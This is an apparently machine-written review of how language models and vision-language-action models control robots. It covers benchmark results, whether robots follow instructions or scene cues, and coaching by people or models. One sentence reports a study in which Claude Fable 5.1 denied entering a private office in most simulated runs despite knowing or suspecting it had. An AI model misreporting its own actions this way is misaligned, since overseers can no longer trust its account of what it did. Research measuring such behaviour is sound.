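Guo and colleagues tested RoboDawn on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated tasks. It succeeded 53.2% of the time with no example of the task, and 73.6% of the time with one demonstration in its input, translated into the same small commands. π0.5 succeeded 46.0% of the time after training on 50 demonstrations of every task, or 2,500 in all. RoboDawn's result with a single example is striking, although the test suits the general model. All the demonstrations came from clean scenes, and the researchers then varied the scenes at random,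 which puts a policy trained only on clean ones at a disadvantage.

Small commands can also work better than ready-made skills. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to a real two-armed robot in different ways. When Astra steered the arms using camera images, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at the harder of two object-selection tests. When it chose predefined movements from text descriptions, it succeeded in only 25% of attempts at the easier test. This resembles SayCan's problem with the coffee, since a text description leaves out details that the image contains.

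A language model's commands to a robot can be too small to be useful. Researchers at Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a trained controller or had simple tools for orientation.

The models have not needed expensive hardware. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that an OpenAI employee gave Astra a cheap robot arm, some paintbrushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge to copy, and that the painting was astonishingly good after five iterations. But Toropov's robot cost about $5 per episode to run. It also needed adjustments for the delay between commands, which *Robot-Use Agents* attributes to slow reasoning and limited internet speeds.

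### How well they work in late 2026

General language models have overtaken dedicated robot models on some rankings within a few months. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from several benchmarks, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 lead its ranking. On five benchmarks Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% between August and November 2026. The share had risen from 17% to 25% over the whole previous year. Playground adds that robots are still slow and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

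The most relevant test for the mug is Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 25, 2026). Each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands in ten household and light industrial tasks. The model practiced each task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart.

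One of the ten tasks was to put a dish from the table into a dishwasher rack. Together, the models got five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts. None of them got any laundry into the washing machine. So a current language model can work out what to do about the coffee, but it will most likely fail to put an empty mug in the rack.

A slightly earlier comparison showed the same unevenness. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* that four leading language models beat dedicated robot policies at following instructions and understanding space on the simulated benchmark RoboColiseum. But all four did worse than Paimon, a dedicated policy, at tasks like opening doors and pouring. In one case, a model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the prompt included a How-level instruction to hold the pot by its handles, the robot lifted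 it with both hands.

Good answers in text do not guarantee good behavior in a robot either. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written scenarios and then in control of a simulated robot. The models were nearly always safe in the written scenarios. In the simulator they often misunderstood their surroundings, and the small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

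Dedicated models have the better record in factories. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on November 10, and Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action (VLA) model. In a trial with Mercedes-Benz, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed. One model, Gemini Robotics ER, tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The pair had a 96% success rate, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026).

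The Chinese news site 凤凰网 points out in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that Google did not disclose the number of attempts or how long the task took. It is also unclear what counts as one success. If 96% is the success rate per bracket, a container of ten would be fully correct only about two times in three ($0.96^{10} \approx 0.66$).

### Where a new procedure could be stored

Suppose the user gives the robot a standing instruction: "When I tell you to clear a mug, put it in the dishwasher, unless there's still coffee in it." The robot has to store this instruction, and there are three places it can do so.

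| Place | Time to learn | How long it lasts | What a person can inspect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation context (the text and images the model receives) | Seconds | Until the conversation ends or the system drops the text | The wording, but not how the model will apply it |
| Library of programs | Seconds to write, longer to test | Until someone changes or deletes it | Every step, down to the skills it calls |
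| Network weights | Hours to weeks | Until further training alters it | Only the robot's behavior, by testing it |

The context is the fastest place to put a new definition, because it is there as soon as the user has spoken. RoboDawn improved from one demonstration using only the context, with no change to the network. But the model loses anything missing from the context, even in the middle of a task. RoboColiseum removed the record of earlier actions from the input of a model that had put a block in a box in all four test layouts. The model then succeeded in only two. In the other two, it picked up the block and kept repeating the same failed attempt to place it.

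Asking a robot what it will do or has done is a poor substitute for inspection. In Bhamidipaty and colleagues' simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it had known or suspected that it had.

A library would store "clear a mug" as a short, named program like the one above. Vocal Sandbox, a 2024 system that people teach by talking to it, stores new commands this way. The user can read the program before the robot moves and see that it will check for coffee first. Later programs can also call it. The user cannot tell from the program whether the gripper will hold the mug, since that depends on the skills the program calls.

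Artificial Analysis' test combines the first two places. After practice, each model keeps only the files it wrote, and every scored attempt starts from a copy of them. A saved note has to go back into the context, where the model interprets it again each time, while saved code runs as written. Both outlast the session, so a language model can keep something like a memory of the procedure even after its context is wiped.

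Storing the procedure in the weights takes much longer. 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, quotes the head of Apptronik, which made the robot in the Mercedes-Benz trial, saying that a few weeks of additional training brought a marked improvement. Adaptation can be faster. Gemini Robotics 2 can adjust to a new robot body in a few hours, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. Training a vision-language model to output movements can also weaken its existing ability to reason and follow instructions, according to evidence cited by Guo and colleagues.

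A robot's design limits where it can store a new definition. A VLA like π0 receives only the current command, images and positions, so a definition from five minutes ago can affect it only through its weights. Hi Robot's upper model could in principle use a definition in its prompt, provided it can translate "clear a mug" into commands π0 has trained on. A planner or a general language model can use definitions from both its context and a library. That is enough for clearing mugs but not for every procedure. For instance, RoboDawn's arm comes to rest after each command, so no program made of those commands could toss a pancake.

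## Do robots act on the words or on the scene?

A new name is useful only if hearing it changes what the robot does, wherever the robot stores the definition. A VLA can score well in training while ignoring the instruction if the camera images alone are enough to predict the recorded movements it learns from.

LIBERO, the most widely used benchmark for VLAs, made this hard to notice. Researchers usually report results on 40 of its simulated tabletop tasks, in four groups of ten called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. The test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except that the objects are moved by amounts too small to see. Outside the Goal group, each scene usually comes with a single task, so a model that recognizes the scene can identify the task without the instruction.

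In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's instruction, "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", with "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx", and the model made nearly the same movement. When they put alphabet soup where the dressing had been, it picked up the soup, and when they put nothing there, it grasped at the air.

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) went further and trained a model without any instructions. It succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 simulated kitchen tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, compared with 47.8% for the same model trained with instructions. They repeated the comparison on LIBERO.

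| Tasks | Trained with instructions | Trained without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoboCasa | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

The ten Goal tasks share one scene, so without the instruction a model has no information about whether, for example, the bowl should go in the drawer or on the stove. Choosing one of the ten tasks at random would succeed about 10% of the time, which is almost exactly the observed success rate.

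Lian and colleagues explain the pattern with an inequality from information theory:

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction $\ell$ that remains after seeing the image $v$. The left side is how much the instruction and the action $a$ reveal about each other beyond what the image already reveals. If every scene has one task, the right side is zero, so the left side must be zero, and a model can't learn to use the words from the recordings. With ten equally likely tasks in one scene, the right side is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits.

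Models trained on the same recordings can differ in whether they follow the instruction or the scene. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several VLAs on two tasks, each shown from its own camera position, then swapped the positions. Some models went for the bowl that matched the camera position instead of the one in the instruction. SmolVLA never made this mistake, though it is much smaller than π0.5.

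### Several tasks for every scene

*LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) removed the shortcut by keeping LIBERO's scenes and adding 59 new tasks, such as putting the bowl on the stove instead of on the plate. In a scene with $k$ tasks, a model that ignores the words can succeed at most $1/k$ of the time. π0.5 succeeded 93.8% of the time on the original 40 tasks and 21.4% on the new ones. It succeeded 29.3% of the time when the instruction named a different object to pick up, but failed all 260 attempts when the instruction named a different destination.

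Some of those failures may have little to do with language, since a new task can also need a movement the model has never practiced. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, therefore recorded which object the robot went for, whether or not it finished the task. They changed only which object the instruction named, and the new object was always visible and within reach. In simulation, four models went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. On a real arm, π0.5 went for the original object 80.8% of the time and the requested one 10.8%.

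### A stove and a hot plate

Rephrasing an instruction can greatly change how often a robot succeeds, so models don't simply ignore the words. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found that π0.5 turned on a simulated stove 100% of the time when told to "switch on the stove" and 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". The older π0's success rate rose by 44 percentage points when they wrote "pepsi" instead of "Pepsi". Adding "purple" before "eggplant" raised its success rate by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another.

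Watts and Cui searched for such cases, so these are extremes. They also did not correct for the number of phrases they compared, so some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance, but a fall from 100% to 2% with 50 attempts per phrase is not. Models also differ in how well they handle paraphrases. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports success rates from 51% to 82% on reworded LIBERO instructions, and warns that a single score for language robustness would depend heavily on how the testers changed the wording.

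Watts and Cui then measured how much of a robot's trouble with unfamiliar tasks comes from the wording. They used a version of π0 that had been *fine-tuned*, or trained further, on a particular set of recordings. Of twelve simulated tasks, five used only nouns from those recordings and seven had at least one new noun. With the standard instructions, π0 did 21 points better on the five tasks with only familiar nouns.

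In each of three rounds, a vision-language model proposed 16 phrasings for each task, and the researchers tested them in simulation. The model saw the scores before proposing the next 16. With the best phrasing for each task, the 21-point gap shrank to 3 points, so the robot could already do most of what it had seemed unable to do. But the search took about 1,700 simulated attempts per task (48 phrasings, 36 attempts each), which is impractical for someone instructing a robot in a kitchen.

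### Words that call up memorized movements

If a model uses an instruction mainly to select a movement it has memorized, it can succeed despite nonsense wording and still fail on a term like "hot plate." Almost any words will work when the scene allows only one such movement, but when it allows several, the words have to resemble those in the training data.

Watts and Cui found that wording affected π0.5 more on tasks from its fine-tuning than on other tasks. They compared 426 pairs of phrasings that differed by a single edit. On the fine-tuned tasks, 44% of the pairs differed significantly in success, by at least 18 percentage points. On other tasks only 5% did, which is about what chance would produce. Deliberately convoluted wording cut success from 97% to 47% on the fine-tuned tasks and had no measurable effect on the others. But a search for better phrases raised success on the other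 tasks from 52% to 66%, so wording has some effect there too.

This seems to conflict with the result for π0, where better wording helped most on the unfamiliar tasks. The two tests probably differ in how their tasks were unfamiliar. π0's unfamiliar tasks had new nouns but still involved moving one object onto or into another, so the right phrase could trigger a movement that worked. π0.5 may have had no suitable movement for many of its unfamiliar tasks.

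The same contrast appears within LIBERO. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) gives results for OpenVLA-OFT, another VLA, on reworded instructions. The model succeeded 99.0% of the time in the Object group, where the scene identifies the task, and 53.2% of the time in the Goal group, where the scene does not.

Words can matter even when the picture would be enough. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every LIBERO instruction with a generic command such as "do something". π0.5's success then averaged 46.9%, far below normal, and was only 10.8% in the Goal group. LIBERO-PRO's nonsense example is therefore a poor guide to what usually happens. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) also had to correct how LIBERO-PRO delivers instructions to the model before using it, which is a reason for caution about LIBERO-PRO's original language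 results.

Chen and colleagues have the most direct evidence for memorized movements. They ran 381 trials of π0.5 with changed instructions or scenes. In 69% of trials, the robot carried out a familiar behavior, usually the scene's original task and sometimes another task from training. For example, when asked to put a plate on the cabinet, it could smoothly put a bowl there instead. It followed the changed request, at least approximately, in 27% of trials and moved incoherently in only 4%.

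The robot still used its cameras to guide its reach, but what it saw did not correct its choice of object. When the researchers swapped two objects and also shifted them by 10 centimeters, the arm adjusted for the shift and reached accurately for the wrong object in all nine trials.

Whether the words or the scene determine a robot's movement depends on the model. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six VLAs by requesting a different object in a familiar scene. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA moved the robot to where the scene's original task would have taken it. π0, its variant π0-FAST and usually π0.5 moved it to where the requested object had been during training, even though the object was now somewhere else.

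For π0.5, this is hard to reconcile with Jiang and colleagues' finding that the model mostly stuck with the original object. The difference may be partly because Zhang and colleagues used only five pairings of scene and request. SmolVLA's result also differs from its result in Gerigk and colleagues' camera test, so a model that avoids one shortcut may still rely on another.

*Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) raises the possibility that How-level instructions, which tell a robot how to perform a task, have little effect if the robot uses words mainly to identify the task.

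### The requested object is encoded in the network

Jiang and colleagues tested whether robots take the wrong object because the request gets lost in the network. They trained a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier used to read a fact from a network's internal activity, and it identified the requested object almost perfectly from the activity of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) had reported over 99% accuracy in a similar test and concluded that the fault lies later, in the part of the network that produces actions.

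A probe shows only that the information is present. The words remain in the input, so we would expect some trace of them to survive. Researchers have to interfere with the information to find out whether the network uses it.

Zhang and colleagues did this with π0.5, in which words can affect the robot's movements by two routes. In the first, a word such as "butter" affects how the network processes the image, and the action generator then uses the processed image. In the second, the action generator uses the words directly. The researchers moved the requested object, blocked one route at a time, and counted how often in 200 attempts the gripper's first grasp was on the right object.

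| Route blocked | Closed on the moved object |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 29 |
| Through the image | 0 |
| Direct | 64 |

The route through the image helped the arm find the object, while the direct route pulled it back to where the object had been in training. An ordinary benchmark would not have revealed this conflict, because in the original scenes both routes lead the arm to the same place. In those scenes, π0.5 reached the object 199 times out of 200 even with the direct route blocked.

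Researchers partly disagree about whether π0.5's attention (the weight it gives to different parts of its input) follows the object named in the instruction. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, attention stays on the tomato sauce when the request changes from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce. Zhang and colleagues found that attention did follow the name for soup and butter, but hardly at all for BBQ sauce. Jiang and colleagues may have picked an unusually difficult object.

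Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, altered instructions in other ways and traced the effects through π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Naming an object that was not in the scene had surprisingly little effect, but reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right", or deleting the instruction had a large effect. They compared every predicted movement with the original recording, so the large effect of changing "left" to "right" does not mean the robot would have gone right. Their quick method of estimating each layer's influence also agreed poorly with exact measurements for π0.5, though it worked well for GR00T.

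Lin, Du and colleagues (*LA4VLA*, 2026) did check the direction of movement, using a smaller VLA trained on short movements. It moved in the instructed direction in 98% of cases when the image matched the instruction, but in only 35% when they kept the instruction and swapped in an image from a movement in the opposite direction. Random guessing would have given 50%, so the image was overriding the words.

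### Changing the request or the training

The easiest remedy is to rewrite the request before it reaches the robot. Watts and Cui had a language model study how well thousands of phrasings worked and write 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" and never using "dish". Another model then applied the rules once to each new request. On twelve tasks not used to write the rules, π0's success rate rose by between 16% and 27% in relative terms. The absolute gains were modest. For requests written by ordinary people, the best result was a rise from 23% to about 29%. For π0.5, similar rules raised the success rate from 93.6% to 97.8% on fine-tuned tasks and made no difference on other tasks.

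More varied instructions during training also help. The π0 in these tests had already trained on rephrased instructions, which improved its success on natural requests by a relative 20%, but it still had swings of up to 61 points. Watts and Cui cite a multilingual study in which training on seven phrasings per task roughly halved the sensitivity to wording. But paraphrases only teach a model that different words can mean the same task, without giving it a scene where different words require different movements.

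Hou and Zhao trained π0.5 on such scenes, and the results got worse as they added tasks. Success rose from 3.75% to 90% with one new task and from 0% to 28% with five, but fell from 26.2% to 6.2% with sixteen, apparently because the model lost some old behaviors that had happened to work. They trained only a small set of added weights on a single graphics card, so a larger training run might do better.

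LangForce changes the training method but keeps the existing recordings. The model learns to predict each movement twice, once from the image alone and once from the image and the words. An extra term in the training objective rewards internal action signals that contain information about the instruction that the image doesn't. This raised the success rate from 55.2% to 66.5% on four tasks in SimplerEnv, a simulator, and from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa. When asked to pick up a red block, a color missing from its training recordings, a real arm succeeded in 9 of 30 attempts, compared with 2 for the same model without the method.

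Zhang and colleagues' correction needs no training. At each step of π0.5's flow matching, they replace the direction $v$ with

$$\tilde{v} = v + 5v_g - v_d$$

where $v_g$ is the difference that the route through the image makes to $v$, and $v_d$ is the difference that the direct route makes. This strengthens the first and cancels the second. When they moved the objects in the Object group, success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original LIBERO tasks slipped from 96.7% to 95.2%.

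The largest improvement on a real robot came from Chen and colleagues, who recorded the same instruction in different layouts so that the words alone no longer determined the movement. Success with objects in new positions rose from 3 out of 40 to 35 out of 40, with no more recordings than before. The layouts have to look different to the robot. In an early simulated version, the researchers mirrored scenes front to back, which changed the required movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

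None of these studies tested a word that a user had just made up. The closest cases are ordinary words missing from a robot's own training, such as "red" for the block, or "pepsi", which worked 39 points better for π0 than "soda". The vision-language models inside these robots had very likely been trained on both words. When one of the LEGO builders calls a tower an "alligator", the word's usual meaning is misleading. A rewriting rule can replace "hot plate" with "stove" because the two are close in meaning, but it can replace "alligator" with building instructions only if someone has defined it. The training methods would need new recordings for each new word.

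A planner in front of the VLA could store the definition of a user's new word and send the VLA only familiar phrases. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a system in which the planner handles rephrased instructions, so they never reach the part that moves the robot. For a new word, the planner would also have to find wording that works for every step and give the steps one at a time. Zhou and colleagues' model could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when given both tasks in a single instruction.

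## Can a robot be talked through a task?

Most of the instructions in the experiments so far named a task and left the rest to the robot. "Put the carrot on the plate" is a What-level instruction of this kind, and "Grasp the carrot by its green end" is a How-level one. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, the October 2026 study that draws this distinction, counts as How-level anything beyond the task itself that could help with it, such as a path to take, a place to grip or a fact about the scene. In symbols,

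$$I(A^\star;\, L^{\text{how}} \mid O,\, L^{\text{what}}) > 0$$

Here $O$ is what the robot observes, $L^{\text{what}}$ and $L^{\text{how}}$ are the two parts of the instruction, and $A^\star$ is an action that accomplishes the task. The inequality means that even when the task and the scene are known, the How-level words still carry information about the right action. Accurate How-level advice should therefore help a robot that uses it, or at least do no harm.

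Teaching a procedure in words depends on this second kind of instruction, because people explain a procedure only when its name isn't enough. A cook who doesn't know what a roux is needs to be told about the butter and the flour. The same instruction can belong to both kinds, since "melt the butter" explains part of how to make a roux but also names a smaller task, leaving open how hot the pan should be. So a coach can either name the robot's next small task or describe the movement itself.

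### Failed attempts, with right and wrong advice

To test whether VLAs use How-level advice, the researchers first let them fail. Five models controlled a simulated WidowX arm in four short tasks from SIMPLER. Three were general VLAs (π0, InternVLA-M1 and QwenGR00T), and two (InstructVLA and LangForce) had designs meant to improve instruction following. For each failed attempt, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro received the video and a timeline from the simulator, and wrote a correction of one or two sentences. One correction was to move the gripper further right, in line with the spoon's handle, before closing it. The researchers checked 50 corrections by hand. The arm could carry out all 50, and 44 identified the real cause of the failure.

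They then reran each failed attempt from the same starting position. In one rerun they changed only the random seed, which determines the noise a policy such as π0 starts from when it generates a movement. In another they kept the old seed and added the correction to the task instruction. In a third they kept the old seed but added a reversed correction, in which Gemini had changed right to left, the spoon's handle to its bowl, and "before closing" to "after opening".

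| Models | Failed attempts | Recovered with a new seed | With the correction | With the reversed correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three general VLAs | 390 | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Two built for instruction following | 294 | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |

The correction and its reversal have the same form and name the same object and destination, and both reruns start from the same position and seed. If the robot recovers more often with the correction, the reason must be what the correction tells it to do. The rerun with a new seed and no advice shows how often a failed attempt succeeds through luck. A robot that used the advice should recover most often with the correction and least often with the reversal. Instead, the general models recovered most often with no advice, and almost equally often with the correction (50 times) and the reversal (46). InternVLA-M1 recovered more often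 with the reversal (21 times) than with the correction (15).

The comparison with luck seems unfair to the corrections, because they were tested with a seed that had already failed. The researchers therefore repeated the test with the new seed. Across all five models, corrections then recovered 10.8% of failures and reversed corrections 10.5%, against 20.9% for the new seed alone. To check whether any extra sentence confuses the models, the researchers also tried a neutral one that asked the robot to follow the task instruction and succeed. It recovered 19.7% of failures even with the old seed, so the harm came from the advice about movement. Giving the advice too early wasn't the problem either, because corrections also recovered fewer failures than a new seed in the cases where things went wrong from the first step, which were nearly half of the total.

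The content of the advice may still have had a small effect. Four of the five models recovered slightly more often with the correction than with its reversal, with totals of 70 and 56 recoveries out of 684. The difference was not statistically significant for any single model, and an effect this small would be of little use to a teacher.

Advice during the attempt worked no better. A second model, Qwen3-VL-8B, watched the arm and sent it instructions, much as Hi Robot's upper model does. When it intervened only after detecting a failure, the general models' success rate went from 69.4% to 68.2%. When it gave an instruction at every check, their rate fell to 56.5%, and the rate for the two models built for instruction following dropped further, by 17 points. This is weaker evidence than the reruns, because a small model watching live may often have given bad advice.

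### One instruction per recording

According to the researchers, this happens because a standard robot recording has one instruction from beginning to end. The arm approaches, grips, lifts and lowers, while the text remains "put carrot on plate". A model can use that text to identify the task and take everything else from the images. Nothing in the recording shows the model how words like "lower" or "to the right" should change the arm's movement.

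To test this, they kept the recordings and changed only the text. They divided each recording into segments and had GPT-5.4 mini write a sentence describing the movement in each one, such as moving down over the spoon until the gripper is at grasping height. This produced 272,662 sentences for 43,771 recordings. They then trained two versions of each of the five models, one with the new sentences and a control without them.

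They then compared the gripper's path under each correction with its path under the reversal. For example, if the correction was to go right and the reversal was to go left, the first path should lie further to the right. The retrained models passed this test in 84.4% of failed attempts, compared with 52.7% for the controls and 53.5% for the original models. Guessing would give about 50%. The two paths were typically 1.7 centimeters apart for the retrained models and about 2 millimeters apart for the others.

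This is good evidence for the explanation, since the recordings were the same. It doesn't show which feature of the new text mattered, because the new sentences changed during the recording and also described movement.

But the retrained models didn't become good at using advice to succeed. When they retried tasks they had failed, they succeeded 12.1% of the time with a correction, 9.6% with a reversed correction and 14.4% with a new random seed. The clearest benefit was that constant advice did less harm, lowering their success rate by 2 percentage points, compared with 13 for the controls. A robot can follow advice and still fail, for example by moving its gripper in the right direction but missing the spoon. The researchers say success in these tasks also depends heavily on the scene and on chance, so it is a poor measure of whether a robot followed the advice.

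They therefore built SIMPLER-IN, a set of three tasks in which the robot needs some information that only the instruction contains. In the first, solid panels 6 centimeters tall stand between the carrot and the plate and along one side of the carrot, but they are transparent and don't appear in the camera image. The instruction mentions the barrier and specifies which side is open. The original, control and retrained models put the carrot on the plate in 52 of 360 attempts, and in all 52 the gripper went over the barrier instead of taking the instructed path.

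The other tasks specify which end of the carrot to grip and which half of a towel to put a spoon on. In successful runs, the original models followed the instruction 54.5% and 52.5% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The retrained models did no better, at 35.3% and 44.4%. Their training sentences mostly described directions of movement and rarely mentioned parts of objects, so the models had learned something about words like "left" but very little about phrases like "the green end".

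The barrier task is a severe test, because lifting the carrot over the panels works and is close to what the models would do anyway. The whole study used one simulated arm and short pick-and-place tasks, a language model wrote the corrections, and retraining was limited. It shows that many current VLAs can't use this kind of advice, but results from several other systems are more encouraging.

### Robots trained on short commands

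In *Yell At Your Robot* (March 2024), Shi, Hu and colleagues taught a real two-armed robot to pack a bag, prepare trail mix and clean a plate. Like Hi Robot, the system used an upper policy to issue short commands and a lower policy to carry them out. A person could say "stop" and then give a command such as "move to the left", which temporarily replaced the upper policy's commands. Spoken corrections raised success rates by 25 to 50 percentage points at the different stages of packing the bag, 30 to 45 for the trail mix and 15 to 25 for the plate.

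The lower policy had already been trained on these commands. While recording demonstrations, operators said aloud what they were about to do, pressing one foot pedal for an ordinary instruction and another for a correction. The researchers also watched early versions of the robot fail, noted the corrections they wanted to give, and recorded demonstrations of them. The bag task alone had 1,200 different commands. When someone said "move to the left", the robot's training already included moving left on command, often after the same kind of mistake.

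*RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) obtained such commands without anyone speaking. A program converted the recorded movements of the robot's arm, gripper and base at each moment into more than 2,500 different phrases, such as "move arm forward and close gripper". The robot's model learned to predict a phrase from the image and the task, then a movement from the image, the task and the phrase. A person could interrupt and type a different phrase. These corrections raised the robot's average success rate on eight difficult tasks, such as opening a pistachio jar, from 40% to nearly 100%.

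In RT-H, the movement a phrase produces depends on the task. If the task is to pull out a napkin, "move arm forward" also moves the arm slightly toward the napkin dispenser and tilts the gripper for the grasp, so the person doesn't have to describe every detail. On tasks unlike those in the recordings, however, the arm could overshoot, and correcting it could then take longer than steering it by hand.

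Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) provide the closest comparison with the failed corrections in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*. They used a real WidowX arm and BridgeData, the collection of recordings that also supplied the sentences for the retraining test. From about 38,000 task labels, they generated nearly two million commands in several styles. A command could name the next small task ("reach for the carrot"), describe a movement ("move left"), or give the image coordinates of an object or a path. During training, these commands replaced the task instruction.

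A person who could use any of these commands, but had to wait at least two seconds between them, got the robot through almost every task. Coordinates worked best when the robot didn't know an object's name, and movements worked best for tasks about spatial relations. Each type of command, used alone, also worked better than giving the whole task as a single instruction.

Chen and colleagues also replaced the person with a general model, Gemini 3.0. In one version, Gemini could name only the next small task. It detected that the robot had confused a mushroom with a hammer and told the robot to drop the mushroom, but then it could only repeat "reach for the hammer", and the robot made the same mistake. When Gemini could also describe movements, it told the robot to "move right and up to the hammer handle". A coach can use such How-level commands to get around a word the robot misunderstands.

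### Naming the next step

In *CoachSI* (November 2026), Tao, Zhang and colleagues used a coach that names steps but never describes how to move. The coach is Qwen3.8-27B, a general vision-language model that they did not train. It looks at the scene, picks the first unfinished step from a list written in advance, and sends that step to the robot in place of the full task instruction. For warming a croissant, the list might include separate instructions to put the croissant in the pan and to turn on a particular burner.

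The robots in this study, in simulated kitchens, could do most of the individual steps but often got stuck between them. The robot controlled by OpenWAM, a model that predicts upcoming video frames as well as movements, succeeded in 79.2% of single-step tasks, and the one controlled by Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a vision-language-action model (VLA), succeeded in 86.2%. But once a robot had made no progress for 320 time steps of a longer task, repeating the task instruction led to no further progress in 97% of cases. Naming the correct next step made the robot 4.6 times as likely to complete it, a gain of 10.5 percentage points. This implies a rise from about 3% to about 13%, so most stalled robots still didn't complete the step.

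Tao and colleagues checked that the content of the words was responsible for the improvement. Paraphrasing the task instruction had almost no effect. Naming the right step made the robot more likely to finish the task than leaving the instruction alone, while naming the wrong step made it less likely. The VLAs on the simulated WidowX did not show this pattern.

They then collected 694 successful coached runs across 18 tasks and trained OpenWAM on them, changing only part of the network that predicts video and not the part that generates movements. After training, the robots' average success without a coach rose from 47.4% to 59.3% across the 18 tasks. The largest gain was on filling a kettle, from 18.3% to 70.0%. The coach that produced this training data read a text description of the objects and the robot instead of looking at camera images. With a coach that had only the images, the average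 was 56.8%. An equal amount of extra training data from human demonstrations raised the average only to 49.4%.

Leaving the image-only coach switched on, without any training, lowered average success to 41.9%. The coach helped the robot succeed in 28.7% of the runs it would have failed alone, or about 15 in every 100 runs overall. Since the average still fell, about 21 in every 100 runs must have gone from success to failure. Some of those failures were probably due to chance, but Tao and colleagues also report that the coach redirected robots that were already doing fine. Training only on the successes avoided this problem.

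*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, April 2026) reports the same kind of coaching on real robots, with a person as the coach. The model is a later relative of π0.5, and its training recordings have labels for each short segment, such as "open the fridge door", as well as for the whole task. The tasks, which could take up to five minutes, were loading an air fryer with a sweet potato, emptying an air fryer and toasting a bagel. According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), a shorter account of the work, when the robot was told only to load the air fryer, it made several false starts and did not finish. It did much better when someone talked it through the task with commands like "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer".

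The company then trained an upper policy on what the coaches had said. The robot could now do the tasks alone about as well as with a live coach, and nobody had to record new demonstrations by steering its arms remotely. Older models, including π0.5, did very poorly under the same coaching. π0.7 was also much better at following instructions that went against habits learned from its recordings, for example when told to put dishes in the trash and trash in the dish bin.

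The tasks were new in the sense that the company had not recorded the robot doing them. After a long search, Physical Intelligence found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, and some similar material in a public dataset. Ai and colleagues say it is hard to tell what is truly unseen in such a large collection. They report typical success rates of 60% to 80% for unseen tasks and unseen combinations of task and robot. They also sometimes gave π0.7 a generated picture of how the scene should look after each step, which improved its results. The picture can show details that the instruction leaves out, such as how to hold the handle when told to "open the fridge door".

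### What the successful robots had in common

| System | Coach | Experience with the coach's kind of command | What the researchers trained on the coaching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original VLAs in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* | Gemini 3.1 Pro or Qwen3-VL-8B | Mostly whole-task instructions | Nothing |
| Yell At Your Robot | Person | Short commands, including corrections | Upper policy |
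| RT-H | Person | More than 2,500 movement phrases | Prediction of phrases |
| Steerable Policies | Person or Gemini 3.0 | Nearly two million commands | Nothing |
| CoachSI | Qwen3.8-27B | Single-step tasks | Prediction of video |
| π0.7 | Person | Labels for short segments | Upper policy |

Coaching worked when the robot had trained on short commands like the coach's, whether the coach was a person or a general model, and whether the commands named steps or described movements. The retraining test is the most direct evidence for this, because retraining on the same recordings with new text was enough to make the arm move in the stated direction.

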